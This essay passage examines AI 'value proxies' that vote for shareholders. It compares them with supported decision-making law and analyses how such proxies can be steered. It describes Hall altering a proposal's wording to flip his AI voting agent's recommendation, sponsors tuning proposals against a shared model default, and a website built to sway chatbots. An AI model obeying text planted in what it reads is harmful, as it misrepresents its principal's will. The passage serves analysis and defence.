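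Any list also needs a rule for matters that aren't on it. Rule 452 may leave a new kind of board-backed proposal to the broker, and Exxon's programme leaves it to the board. The approach in Rule 14a-4 suits a personal proxy better. Because the proxy can normally reach the shareholder, it should ask her about any new subject. It should use its own judgement only when the matter came up too late to ask her and she has agreed to let it do so. It should then tell her about the vote promptly and ask whether to add the subject to her list.

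## What supported decision-making law requires when a person's will is unclear

The shareholder can limit her proxy's authority or dismiss the proxy. Many disabled people have had no such power over their guardians, who could make decisions for them and overrule them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted by the General Assembly in 2006, calls on states to replace guardians with people who help someone make her own decisions. Lawyers have therefore had to work out what a helper should do when nobody can tell what the person wants, which is much the same problem the shareholder's proxy has with the voice proposal.

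### From deciding for people to helping them decide

Under Article 12 of the convention, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and act on them, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. States must give disabled people access to the support they need to use that capacity.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, explained this article in *General comment No. 1* (2014) because it thought states had generally misunderstood it. The committee distinguishes legal capacity, which includes the legal power to decide, from mental capacity, which is skill at making decisions. Everyone's skill varies, but many states took that power away from people who failed a test of their skill. The committee objects that states apply such tests in a discriminatory way and assume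 they can see accurately into someone's mind. It thinks a person who has trouble deciding should keep the right to decide and get help, such as a trusted friend to talk to, a bank form in plain language or a chance to plan ahead.

States must also abolish substitute decision-making, not just offer support alongside it. The committee defines a substitute system by three features. The system removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for one decision. Someone else can appoint the decision-maker, possibly against her will. And the decision-maker follows a view of her objective best interests instead of her own will and preferences. A shareholder who delegates her votes to a value proxy is using her legal capacity. The proxy has none of the three features if she appointed it freely, can overrule it, and wants it to follow her wishes.

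When a person's wishes remain unclear after "significant efforts" to determine them, the committee requires that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" replace any decision based on her best interests. The people around her first help her decide, and if that fails, they interpret her wishes from whatever evidence they have. The committee doesn't say what they should do if that evidence is insufficient.

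### What statutes do when the evidence runs out

National laws agree fairly well that the first step is to help a person make her own decision. Under section 1 of England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help her have failed. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* has nearly the same rule. In the United States, Washington State passed the *Uniform guardianship, conservatorship, and other protective arrangements act* (2019), its version of a 2017 act by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*, a court can appoint a guardian only if the adult can't manage even with supported decision-making or "technological assistance", so software that explains a decision well enough could keep someone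 out of guardianship.

The laws differ on what happens after attempts to help a person decide have failed. The table compares section 4 of England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, section 8 of the Irish Act, the Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* and the Texas Estates Code's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015).

| Law | What the decision-maker does with her wishes | What happens if they don't settle the matter |
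|---|---|---|
| England | Considers her "past and present wishes and feelings", beliefs and values | Decides in her best interests, as in every other case |
| Ireland | Must "give effect" to her past and present will and preferences, as far as practicable | Has no separate rule, but must always act "for the benefit of the relevant person" |
| Washington | Makes the decision she would make if she were able | Decides in her best interests |
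| Texas | Helps her understand her options and communicate her decision | Can't decide for her |

Suppose a brain injury leaves a woman unable to choose where to live. She always wanted to be near her sister, who lives in a city, but she also hated cities. An English decision-maker has to consider both preferences but could still choose a care home somewhere else because it is safer. According to its official notes, the English Act leaves "best interests" undefined because the Act covers too wide a range of decisions. An Irish decision-maker has a stronger duty to follow her wishes, but the Irish Act doesn't say which of them to follow or how to weigh them against her benefit.

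The guardian in Washington must choose the home the woman would have chosen, unless it would unreasonably harm her. Because her wishes conflict, the guardian may be unable to tell which home that is, and would then decide based on her best interests. These include whatever a reasonable person in her position would consider, "including consequences for others". The guardian also must not substitute personal moral or religious values for hers, which is hard to avoid when her values don't settle the question.

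Texas's supported decision-making law covers disabled adults who need help with everyday decisions but whom a court wouldn't consider incapacitated. The agreement they sign contains the sentence "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me." If a woman were able to choose between two places to live but hadn't made up her mind, her supporter could visit both with her and explain the costs, but would then have to wait for her to decide.

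### Why the best interpretation isn't simply the true one

Skowron (2019) argues in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* that the best interpretation of someone's wishes can't be defined as the most accurate one, because interpreting a person can change what she wants.

Skowron begins with an ordinary conversation. While out shopping with Janet, Steve says he wants to go home. She assumes he means their house, but he is tired of London and means Scotland. He had this wish before she misunderstood it, and it led him to correct her. In another example, Zhuangzi asks Huizi what he wants to eat. Huizi isn't sure until Zhuangzi mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and then he decides fish would be perfect. Skowron thinks Huizi formed this preference himself in response to the suggestion, so it would be a mistake to credit Zhuangzi with uncovering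 an unconscious desire for fish.

Steve has a view that was never recorded, so accuracy is a good test of a guess about it. Huizi doesn't form a view until Zhuangzi speaks. If the shareholder, like Huizi, hasn't formed a view on the voice proposal, her proxy should also be judged on how it influences her.

Judging carers by how accurately they report a person's wishes can reward bad influence. Skowron describes a carer who asks "are you really sure?" whenever a dependent woman shows some independence, but never when she gives way. After enough years the woman may stop wanting independence, and the carer could then truthfully report that she doesn't want it.

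A test of proxies could have the same result. Suppose the shareholder has no view yet, and would vote no 60% of the time after reading both sides but yes 90% of the time after reading only the company's estimate of the savings. A proxy that shows her only the estimate and predicts yes will be right more often than one that shows her both sides and predicts no. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would choose the proxy that had steered her.

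Skowron instead proposes judging the process of interpretation by the rights in the convention as well as by accuracy. An interpreter may begin by presuming that a disabled person wants the same chance of a paid job as anyone else, but has to give her an opportunity to reject it. If she isn't eating, the interpreter can raise concerns about her welfare, for instance by telling her that people need food, but can't disregard what she says and does and conclude that she "really" wants to eat. An interpretation obtained by abusing or deceiving her isn't the best one, even if it correctly describes her present wishes.

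A person's wishes may also conflict. Gary has a severe learning disability, enjoys his life and is terrified of hospitals. He probably has pneumonia, which only a hospital can treat. Even with every possible help, he may be unable to weigh his fear against his wish to live, so someone else may have to choose. Skowron thinks that person must openly admit to making the choice, using what they know of Gary's conflicting wishes and his rights. It would be misleading to claim that the "authentic" Gary wants to go to hospital, because Gary hasn't resolved the conflict. By contrast, if Kirsty talks to a supporter and concludes that a beer with old friends isn't worth the risk of losing control, it does no harm to call that her authentic wish, because she settled the matter herself.

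The same distinction applies to the voice proposal. If the shareholder weighs savings against consent after her proxy explains the choice, the vote expresses her view. If the proxy weighs them for her, it shouldn't tell her it has found out what she really wants, even if she has allowed it to vote.

### Hidden substitution and hard cases

*Realising 'will, preferences and rights'* (2019) calls Skowron's claim that preferences respond to interpretation, and that this is fatal to the search for a true one, "a bridge too far". People usually take each other's wishes at face value, and someone who goes out to buy an ice cream doesn't need an interpreter. The article also doubts that the UN committee meant best interpretation to apply outside the rare cases where a person's wishes can't be determined. It is probably right about the committee's intention, but both sides have a point when it comes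 to a proxy. The shareholder's support for cheap disclosure needs little interpretation, while she may have no view on workers' consent until someone asks her.

A more troubling objection is that interpretation lets one person's decision pass for another's. Skowron quotes Adrian Ward's warning about a supporter's views "masquerading as the supported decision of the adult". Lucy Series doubts that claiming to know a person's true will better than they do justifies coercion any better than appealing to their best interests. Mary Donnelly objects that the best interpretation standard does not account for the things nobody can know about another person.

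Skowron replies that these criticisms work mainly against people who equate the best interpretation with the true one. An interpreter who admits to settling Gary's conflict isn't claiming to have discovered Gary's answer. But this reply depends on interpreters noticing when they have settled a question themselves. A father who dislikes cities may sincerely believe that his daughter dislikes them too, and a proxy that falls back on its model's default can still give reasons in the shareholder's name. The developer would need to check for this from outside, such as by running the model without the shareholder's file.

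Clinicians worry most about people whose wishes change with an illness. Someone in a manic episode may do things she is later deeply ashamed of, and then ask why nobody stopped her. The psychiatrist George Szmukler separates a person's will, meaning her deeply held and fairly stable values, from her current preferences, and gives the will priority when the two seriously conflict. *Realising ‘will, preferences and rights’* finds this persuasive for some cases of psychosis, but notes that the boundary between will and preferences is blurry. Dementia can leave someone with what looks like a new personality, and it isn't obvious that her old values should still bind her.

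Skowron would let a person's rights outweigh her expressed preference only when support without coercion has a realistic chance of changing her mind, or when there is genuine doubt about what she means. His example is Iris, who has recurrent depression, has stopped taking her medication and says that she wants to die. She has overcome such wishes before, so her nurses should try to persuade her to accept help and shouldn't treat the statement as the whole of her will.

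In *Principle 3* (2014), the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) proposed that a representative should follow a person's current wishes or, if nobody can determine them, do what she would probably want. If that is also impossible to determine, the representative should uphold her human rights and restrict them as little as possible. This last step does not depend on interpreting her will. The representative could override her wishes only to prevent harm.

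The ALRC distrusted best interpretation as a last resort because courts had tried similar standards, which it warned create a "legal fiction" that confuses what the person wants with what seems reasonable to others. In a leading English case, for example, Lord Eldon considered what a reasonable and ordinary man would do with his surplus income if he were in the position of a "lunatic". The commission preferred an openly objective standard when there is no evidence of the person's own wishes.

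The New South Wales Council for Intellectual Disability replied that rights often conflict. It feared that only highly educated people could balance them, which would exclude practical relatives who had known the person all her life. Disability lawyers in Galway thought representatives should keep to the best interpretation even where rights conflict, because otherwise representatives could choose whichever balance they liked. The lawyers accepted that this leads to hard results. Many people with anorexia want to live but prefer not to eat, and under this approach doctors could feed such a person by tube only if she agreed.

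*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* takes the opposite view of hard cases, arguing that a substitute may have to decide for a person to protect all of that person's rights together. Most of these disputes concern people in danger, but the ALRC's openness about its last step would be useful in safer cases too, because outsiders can check whether someone followed a stated rule more easily than a claim to know another person's mind.

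Governments have been slow to abolish substitute decision-making. The International Disability Alliance's *IDA’s Compilation of CRPD Committee’s Concluding Observations* (2025) lists findings on nine countries and the European Union from the first nine months of 2025. The CRPD Committee urged all ten to establish or expand supported decision-making. It found that, despite reforms, Finland still had large numbers of disabled people under guardianship. It criticised British Columbia's mental health law for overriding patients' rights by deeming them to have consented to treatment. Viet Nam had done nothing to replace guardianship for people with psychosocial or intellectual disabilities. The committee's findings aren't legally binding, although Skowron notes that states that disagree should offer good counter-arguments.

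### How supporters influence people

A supporter who is not allowed to make a person's decisions can still strongly influence those decisions. The committee considers influence undue when there are signs of "fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation" between the two. Protection against undue influence must still leave the person free to take risks and make mistakes.

The Texas Estates Code sets safeguards for supported decision-making agreements. The adult and the supporter must sign in front of two witnesses or a notary. The supporter must act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest. If the supporter is the best person to provide the adult with a paid service, the adult can name someone else to help plan that service. The agreement ends if the state finds that the supporter has abused, neglected or exploited the adult. Anyone who knows about the agreement and has reason to suspect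 such treatment must report it.

Everyday steering by supporters may not trigger any of these protections. *Realising 'will, preferences and rights'*, which draws on fieldwork about decision support, describes how supporters can open up experiences that give a person more options, or guide her towards the options the supporters themselves prefer. Their influence ranges from gentle persuasion to moral blackmail. The article also emphasises that good support takes a lot of emotional work and warns against expecting a new law to change practice by itself.

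It remains unclear how often or how far supporters steer the people they support, and the article describes the practical implications of the convention's principle as poorly understood. Some steering may be unintentional. A supporter who believes that someone can't take part in decisions may overlook signs of that person's preferences. Similarly, a proxy that concludes too early that its principal has no view might stop looking for signs of one.

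Simplifying a question can also steer the answer. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman with a learning disability whether she is happy with where she lives, then simplifies the question to "Is your room all right?" The new wording sets a lower standard, so she may sound more contented than she is. A proxy that simplifies a ballot question for a busy principal could make a similar mistake.

People with intellectual disabilities often have small social networks made up mostly of close relatives, according to research discussed in *Realising ‘will, preferences and rights’*, so there may be nobody to offset one supporter's influence. The shareholder probably has friends, newspapers and colleagues to consult, but if she relies on her proxy to save time, its message may be the only thing she reads about the voice proposal.

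### A principal who can decide for herself

Texas's agreements are the closest legal parallel to the shareholder's situation because they cover adults who can make their own decisions. On a new subject, her proxy could start as that kind of supporter, finding the company's filing, explaining what the proposal would change and casting the vote she chose. On familiar subjects, it could keep voting under the authority she has already given it. The committee wants support to build people's confidence and skills so that they need less of it later, if they wish. A proxy could do the same by explaining the conflict between savings and consent well enough for the shareholder to give it a rule for future proposals.

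If she doesn't reply and has authorised the proxy to vote anyway, the proxy should show her how it interpreted her record. For the voice proposal, it could write, "You have usually opposed higher costs. I found nothing you have said about workers' consent. I gave more weight to cost, but that was my choice." The last sentence follows Skowron's advice about Gary. It also shows her what to correct, unlike a statement that the proxy is 62% confident.

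The shareholder should be able to correct her proxy easily, and other people may be able to help. Under Article 12, measures affecting someone's legal capacity must last for the shortest possible time, and an independent body must review them regularly. The committee adds that a person must be able to end support whenever she likes, and that third parties need a way to challenge a supporter who isn't following her wishes. A proxy could adopt a small version of that third-party check by letting the shareholder name someone who may question its votes. Her sister, for example, might remember an argument about recorded phone calls that appears nowhere in her messages.

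The Irish and Texan laws also limit what a helper may find out. Under the Irish Act, someone intervening in a person's affairs may seek only information that the decision reasonably requires, and may not use it for another purpose. Developers of value proxies usually want to collect more than that, since more data may improve the preference model. The Irish rule would allow the proxy to search the shareholder's messages for her views on recordings, if she agreed, but would count against collecting her medical history in case it proved useful later.

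Other parts of these laws don't suit the shareholder. The Washington guardian and the ALRC's representative can depart from a person's wishes to prevent harm. A proxy for a capable adult shouldn't have that power, because the adult is entitled to vote foolishly. Also, someone has to act on Gary's pneumonia, whereas the shareholder's proxy can usually leave her vote uncast.

Supported decision-making law mostly concerns a person's control over her own life, such as where she lives or which treatment she accepts. The voice proposal mainly affects other people. The ALRC's fallback would help little with it, because the shareholder's own human rights hardly depend on the result, while the employees' privacy may. If the proxy voted to protect the employees, it would be making its own moral judgement, not interpreting her will. She could tell the proxy in advance to vote that way when her will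 is unclear, or to abstain.

Finally, good support takes time, and the shareholder wanted to save time. The committee accepts that anyone may refuse support, and that some disabled people want equal legal capacity without it. The shareholder can likewise let her proxy vote on the auditors without helping her think the question through, and still ask for that help on the voice proposal.

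## How interested parties and shared models can distort a proxy's guesses

A supporter can steer someone by how he explains her options, and a principal faces a similar risk from people she never chose. Companies, investors and DAO members write the proposals her proxy reads, and most of them want a particular result. Their wording influences the proxy most on questions she never considered, because the proxy has little else to base a guess on.

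In the linear model of the shareholder's values, the proxy's estimate of how much she cares about disclosure has a precision of 21 after her 20 ratings, while its estimate for consent still has a precision of 1. Suppose the voice proposal includes a claim that investors like her don't mind companies reusing recordings, and the proxy gives that claim as much weight as one of her own ratings. Its estimate for consent would move halfway towards the value the claim implies, while a similar claim about disclosure would move its disclosure estimate only 1/22 of the way. The proxy shouldn't count a sponsor's claims as evidence about her at all, but a language model receives her file and the proposal as one stretch of text and doesn't reliably distinguish between them.

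### Proposals written to persuade

*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to check whether the text of DAO proposals suggested how to vote. One model, Llama 3.3, found a suggestion in 24,581 of 89,479 proposals, or 27%. The researchers don't treat this as proof that proposers meant to steer anyone or that voters followed the suggestions. Recommending your own proposal is acceptable, and human voters know to allow for it.

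Andrew Hall found that he could change his voting agent's recommendation without changing what a proposal asked for. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary of his views on corporate governance, then giving the agent a real proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. He then altered the proposal's text, and the agent recommended voting yes. It took him about ten minutes to work out how to do this. Hall finds that current models often catch this kind of tampering, but he no longer lets his agent vote unsupervised.

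This was one agent and one proposal, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. The choice of proposal probably mattered too. Hall likes transparency, which counts in favour of a report, but dislikes proposals he thinks put ideology before evidence, which counted against this one. An agent weighing two of its principal's values against each other is easier to sway than one applying a single clear rule, and the shareholder's proxy has to weigh two values on the voice proposal.

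Wording can greatly affect a model's answers even if nobody tampers with it. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of the same dilemma, 20 times each. Everyone in the world chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, but people who choose B die if fewer than half choose it. When the prompt opened with the safety of choosing A, the models picked B in 4.3% of trials. When it included a statement that everyone survives if most people choose B, they picked B in 68.8%. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%.

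These models had no principal to represent, so the experiment measured how wording changes a model's default. This still matters for a proxy because it falls back on that default when its principal's file contains nothing useful. A detailed file might well reduce the effect, but Wang and Zhang didn't test that.

*FlockVote* (2025) reports a similar problem in its simulation of US presidential elections, where changing the order of the options was enough to make simulated swing voters switch sides.

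An interested party can also influence what a proxy reads elsewhere. In *The Washington Post*'s tests before the 2026 US midterm elections, ChatGPT cited the website Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the site as one man's AI-generated project, built to influence chatbots. A proxy that looks up an unfamiliar subject could easily rely on a site like this, especially if little else has been written about it.

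### Instructions and the people who write them

Hall also imitated a proxy adviser, a firm that tells large investors how to vote. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 the principles of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two firms that dominate the business, and compared its answers with the firm's real recommendations on 35 shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. He appears to have tried different instructions on the same 35 proposals, so agreement on new ones might be lower.

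Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted the rate of agreement. Hall concludes that an investor can't escape ideology by handing its votes to an AI system, because some of the ideology ends up in the instructions.

Detailed instructions made the imitation adviser much harder to manipulate than a model without the ISS principles, which changed its answers in response to many kinds of rewording. Hall still got the adviser to reverse its position on one proposal, about a report on Disney's diversity programmes. This suggests that the shareholder can partly protect herself by writing down her principles, but only on subjects those principles cover.

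Hall built his agents in response to news that JPMorgan Chase was replacing proxy advisers with an AI system. According to Banking Dive, the bank's asset management arm told clients in January 2026 that it would stop using outside proxy advisers for votes at US companies. An in-house tool called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) adds that the tool would make recommendations to portfolio managers, so people would still have a part in the decisions. Proxy IQ serves the manager and doesn't learn each investor's values, so it isn't a personal value proxy, but it shows how large numbers of votes could come to depend on one system.

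In *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, Torrenzano (2026) argues that JPMorgan may be making itself the new gatekeeper. Hall expects something similar across the industry. If three AI systems came to control most proxy votes, activists and companies would study those systems instead of trying to persuade shareholders.

Morningstar found that support for shareholder proposals changed little in 2026, the first voting season after JPMorgan and other managers reduced their reliance on proxy advisers, although fewer proposals reached a vote. These totals don't isolate the effect of Proxy IQ, and most proposals are of familiar kinds. Other investors are being more cautious. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes two pilots in 2026 in which investors ran an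 AI voting system alongside their existing process to compare the results.

### When thousands of proxies share a default

A mistaken vote by one small shareholder's proxy hardly matters to the result. The same mistake by thousands of proxies can reverse it.

Suppose every shareholder has one vote and a proxy to cast it, and 52% of them oppose the voice proposal. For 30% of the shareholders, spread evenly between the two sides, the proxy has no evidence about consent and votes yes because that is its model's default. Every other proxy votes correctly. Recorded opposition is then

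0.52 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.364,

or 36.4%. A proposal that most shareholders oppose passes with 63.6% of the vote, which looks like a landslide.

It takes far fewer than 30% of the proxies to change the result. If a share *o* of shareholders oppose a proposal and a share *s* of all the votes come from a default in favour, the proposal passes when *o*(1 − *s*) is less than one half, which means

*s* > 1 − 0.5/*o*.

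| Shareholders opposed | Default votes needed to reverse the result |
|---|---|
| 52% | More than 3.8% |
| 55% | More than 9.1% |
| 60% | More than 16.7% |
| 70% | More than 28.6% |

Even if only a fifth of shareholders used a proxy, and 30% of those proxies followed the default, the proxies following the default would cast 6% of all votes, enough to reverse a 52% majority.

Independent errors do much less harm. Suppose the proxies without evidence flip coins instead of following a default. About half of them vote no, adding about 15 points to the 36.4, so recorded opposition is about 51.4%. The opponents' margin typically shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, but they still win. With 10,000 shareholders, the coin flips would reverse the result in fewer than one in a million such ballots. With 100 shareholders, they would reverse it about three times in ten, because chance imbalances are proportionally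 larger in a small group.

Even with independent errors, a group of very inaccurate proxies can produce the wrong result. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the Stanford students' agents matched 62% of the students' votes. If all 10,000 proxies were that accurate and their errors were independent, expected opposition would be 50.5%, and the result would be wrong about one time in six. A million such proxies would almost never get the result wrong, but adding more proxies with the same default doesn't help.

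Real systems can lean one way like this. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with a model based on experts' ratings of the parties. The two made the same choice for just under 70% of voters. The language model was much more likely than the expert model to recommend the far-right AfD, and it rarely recommended two parties of the left, Die Linke and the BSW. The expert model is an imperfect guide to how someone should vote, since it leaves out many things voters care about, but random errors would be unlikely to favour one party so clearly.

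Giving the model more of the user's views may not remove its own bias, as the drift towards model defaults in *From Delegates to Trustees* suggests. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made language models choose a side on questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. It then measured how much their advice shifted with the user's stated position and how much with the side they had chosen. The balance varied between models, depending on how each was trained.

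A sponsor can exploit a shared default without knowing anything about individual shareholders. He can run the same model with no principal's file and try different wordings of his proposal until the model favours a yes vote. Hall imagines political campaigns doing this with ballot measures by 2028. The shareholders' own records would limit the effect on a familiar subject, but on a new one the same wording could sway every proxy that lacks evidence of its shareholder's views.

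### What the remedies cost

Hall recommends that voting agents judge a proposal by what it would require the company to do and discount claims about who supports it. His own agent changed its vote because it believed invented claims of support. But this approach also discounts real endorsements, which can be useful. If the shareholder trusts a particular trade union on workplace matters, its opposition to the voice proposal may be the best evidence her proxy can find. The proxy could use the union's position if she has named the union as a guide and the proxy has confirmed the position on the union's own website.

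A proxy that ignores endorsements still has the model's default attitude to AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), simulated boards of AI members scored sound and flawed proposals. Labels stating a proposal's source changed the scores only a little, and the boards' attitude to AI had a much larger effect. Boards that trusted AI rated flawed proposals for delegating work to it as more feasible and less risky than sceptical boards did, and neutral boards' ratings were generally closer to those of the trusting boards. A proxy with no instructions about AI might be similarly generous to a proposal for training AI on employees' voices.

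Paraphrase tests can catch some of these cases before a vote, and Hall wants AI companies to warn users when a small change in wording would reverse a recommendation. These warnings would give the shareholder more questions to answer.

The organisation could also publish how many votes its members' proxies extrapolated. In the 52% example, the published result would be:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
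| Votes based on the principal's record | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| Extrapolated votes | 30.0% | 0% |
| Total | 63.6% | 36.4% |

Anyone reading this could see that the proposal passed only because of guesses, and that the guesses all went the same way. But developers would have a reason to label as few votes as possible "extrapolated", so the organisation would need a common definition and someone to check that developers follow it. It should also keep the figures private until voting ends, or sponsors could see which proposals had the most proxies to sway.

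Publishing the figures won't change the result unless the organisation has decided beforehand how to respond to them. It could, for example, adopt a rule that delays the result whenever extrapolated votes exceed the winning margin, as they do here (30 points against 27.2). It could then ask a random sample of the people whose proxies had guessed. If 400 of them replied and 52% were opposed, estimated opposition among all shareholders would be 52%, give or take about 1.5 points. That would be a strong reason to reopen the vote, and most shareholders wouldn't have to be asked. The survey works only if the people who reply are typical of those who don't, and some decisions can't wait for one.

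Using varied models helps to the extent that their defaults differ. If a third of the proxies without evidence ran on models that favoured a no, recorded opposition would rise from 36.4% to 46.4%, and the proposal would still pass. It would fail, as it should, only if more than about 45% of those proxies voted no. Hall suggests offering models with a range of ideologies so that users can choose one that suits them. A shareholder might choose well on familiar political issues, but she can't easily tell which model shares her view of recorded voices before she has formed that view.

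Models from different companies can also make the same mistake because they draw on the same sources. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models from three companies 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. All five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, although other parties held broadly similar positions. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) explains that the party's newspaper is free online, while major Japanese news outlets block AI systems from accessing their articles. The models treated the party paper as ordinary news. They showed no uniform left-wing bias when the profiles contained no policy positions, so testing only their default leanings would have missed the problem.

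Using different models also helps less if the proxies confer before voting, since they may talk each other into the same answer. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* asks whether cryptography could keep agents' deliberations private until they vote.

The simplest remedy is for proxies without evidence to abstain. In the original example, this leaves 36.4% of shareholders against and 33.6% in favour, so 52% of the votes cast are against, as they should be. Abstentions can still affect the quorum, and under some counting rules they have the same effect as a vote against.

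The result is right only because the missing evidence is spread evenly. Suppose instead that the proxies of 40% of opponents and 20% of supporters lack evidence. About 30% of all proxies still abstain, but now 31.2% of shareholders are recorded against the proposal and 38.4% in favour. Opposition is 44.8% of the votes cast, so the proposal passes again. Even a much smaller difference would be enough, since if 20% of supporters' proxies abstain, the proposal passes when more than about 26% of opponents' proxies abstain.

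On the voice proposal, proxies would probably have more evidence about some people than others. Someone who objects to companies keeping recordings of their staff may also refuse to let a proxy read her messages. Her proxy would then have less evidence than the proxy of a neighbour who doesn't mind, and would abstain more often. People who write little online, or who joined the organisation recently, would also lose votes this way.

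When few members of a group respond to a poll, pollsters give extra weight to those who do. Few organisations would accept this in an election, because some people's votes would count more than once. An organisation could instead compare abstention rates between groups and have the proxies that abstain most ask their principals more questions, though those people would then have to do more work than others to have their votes counted.
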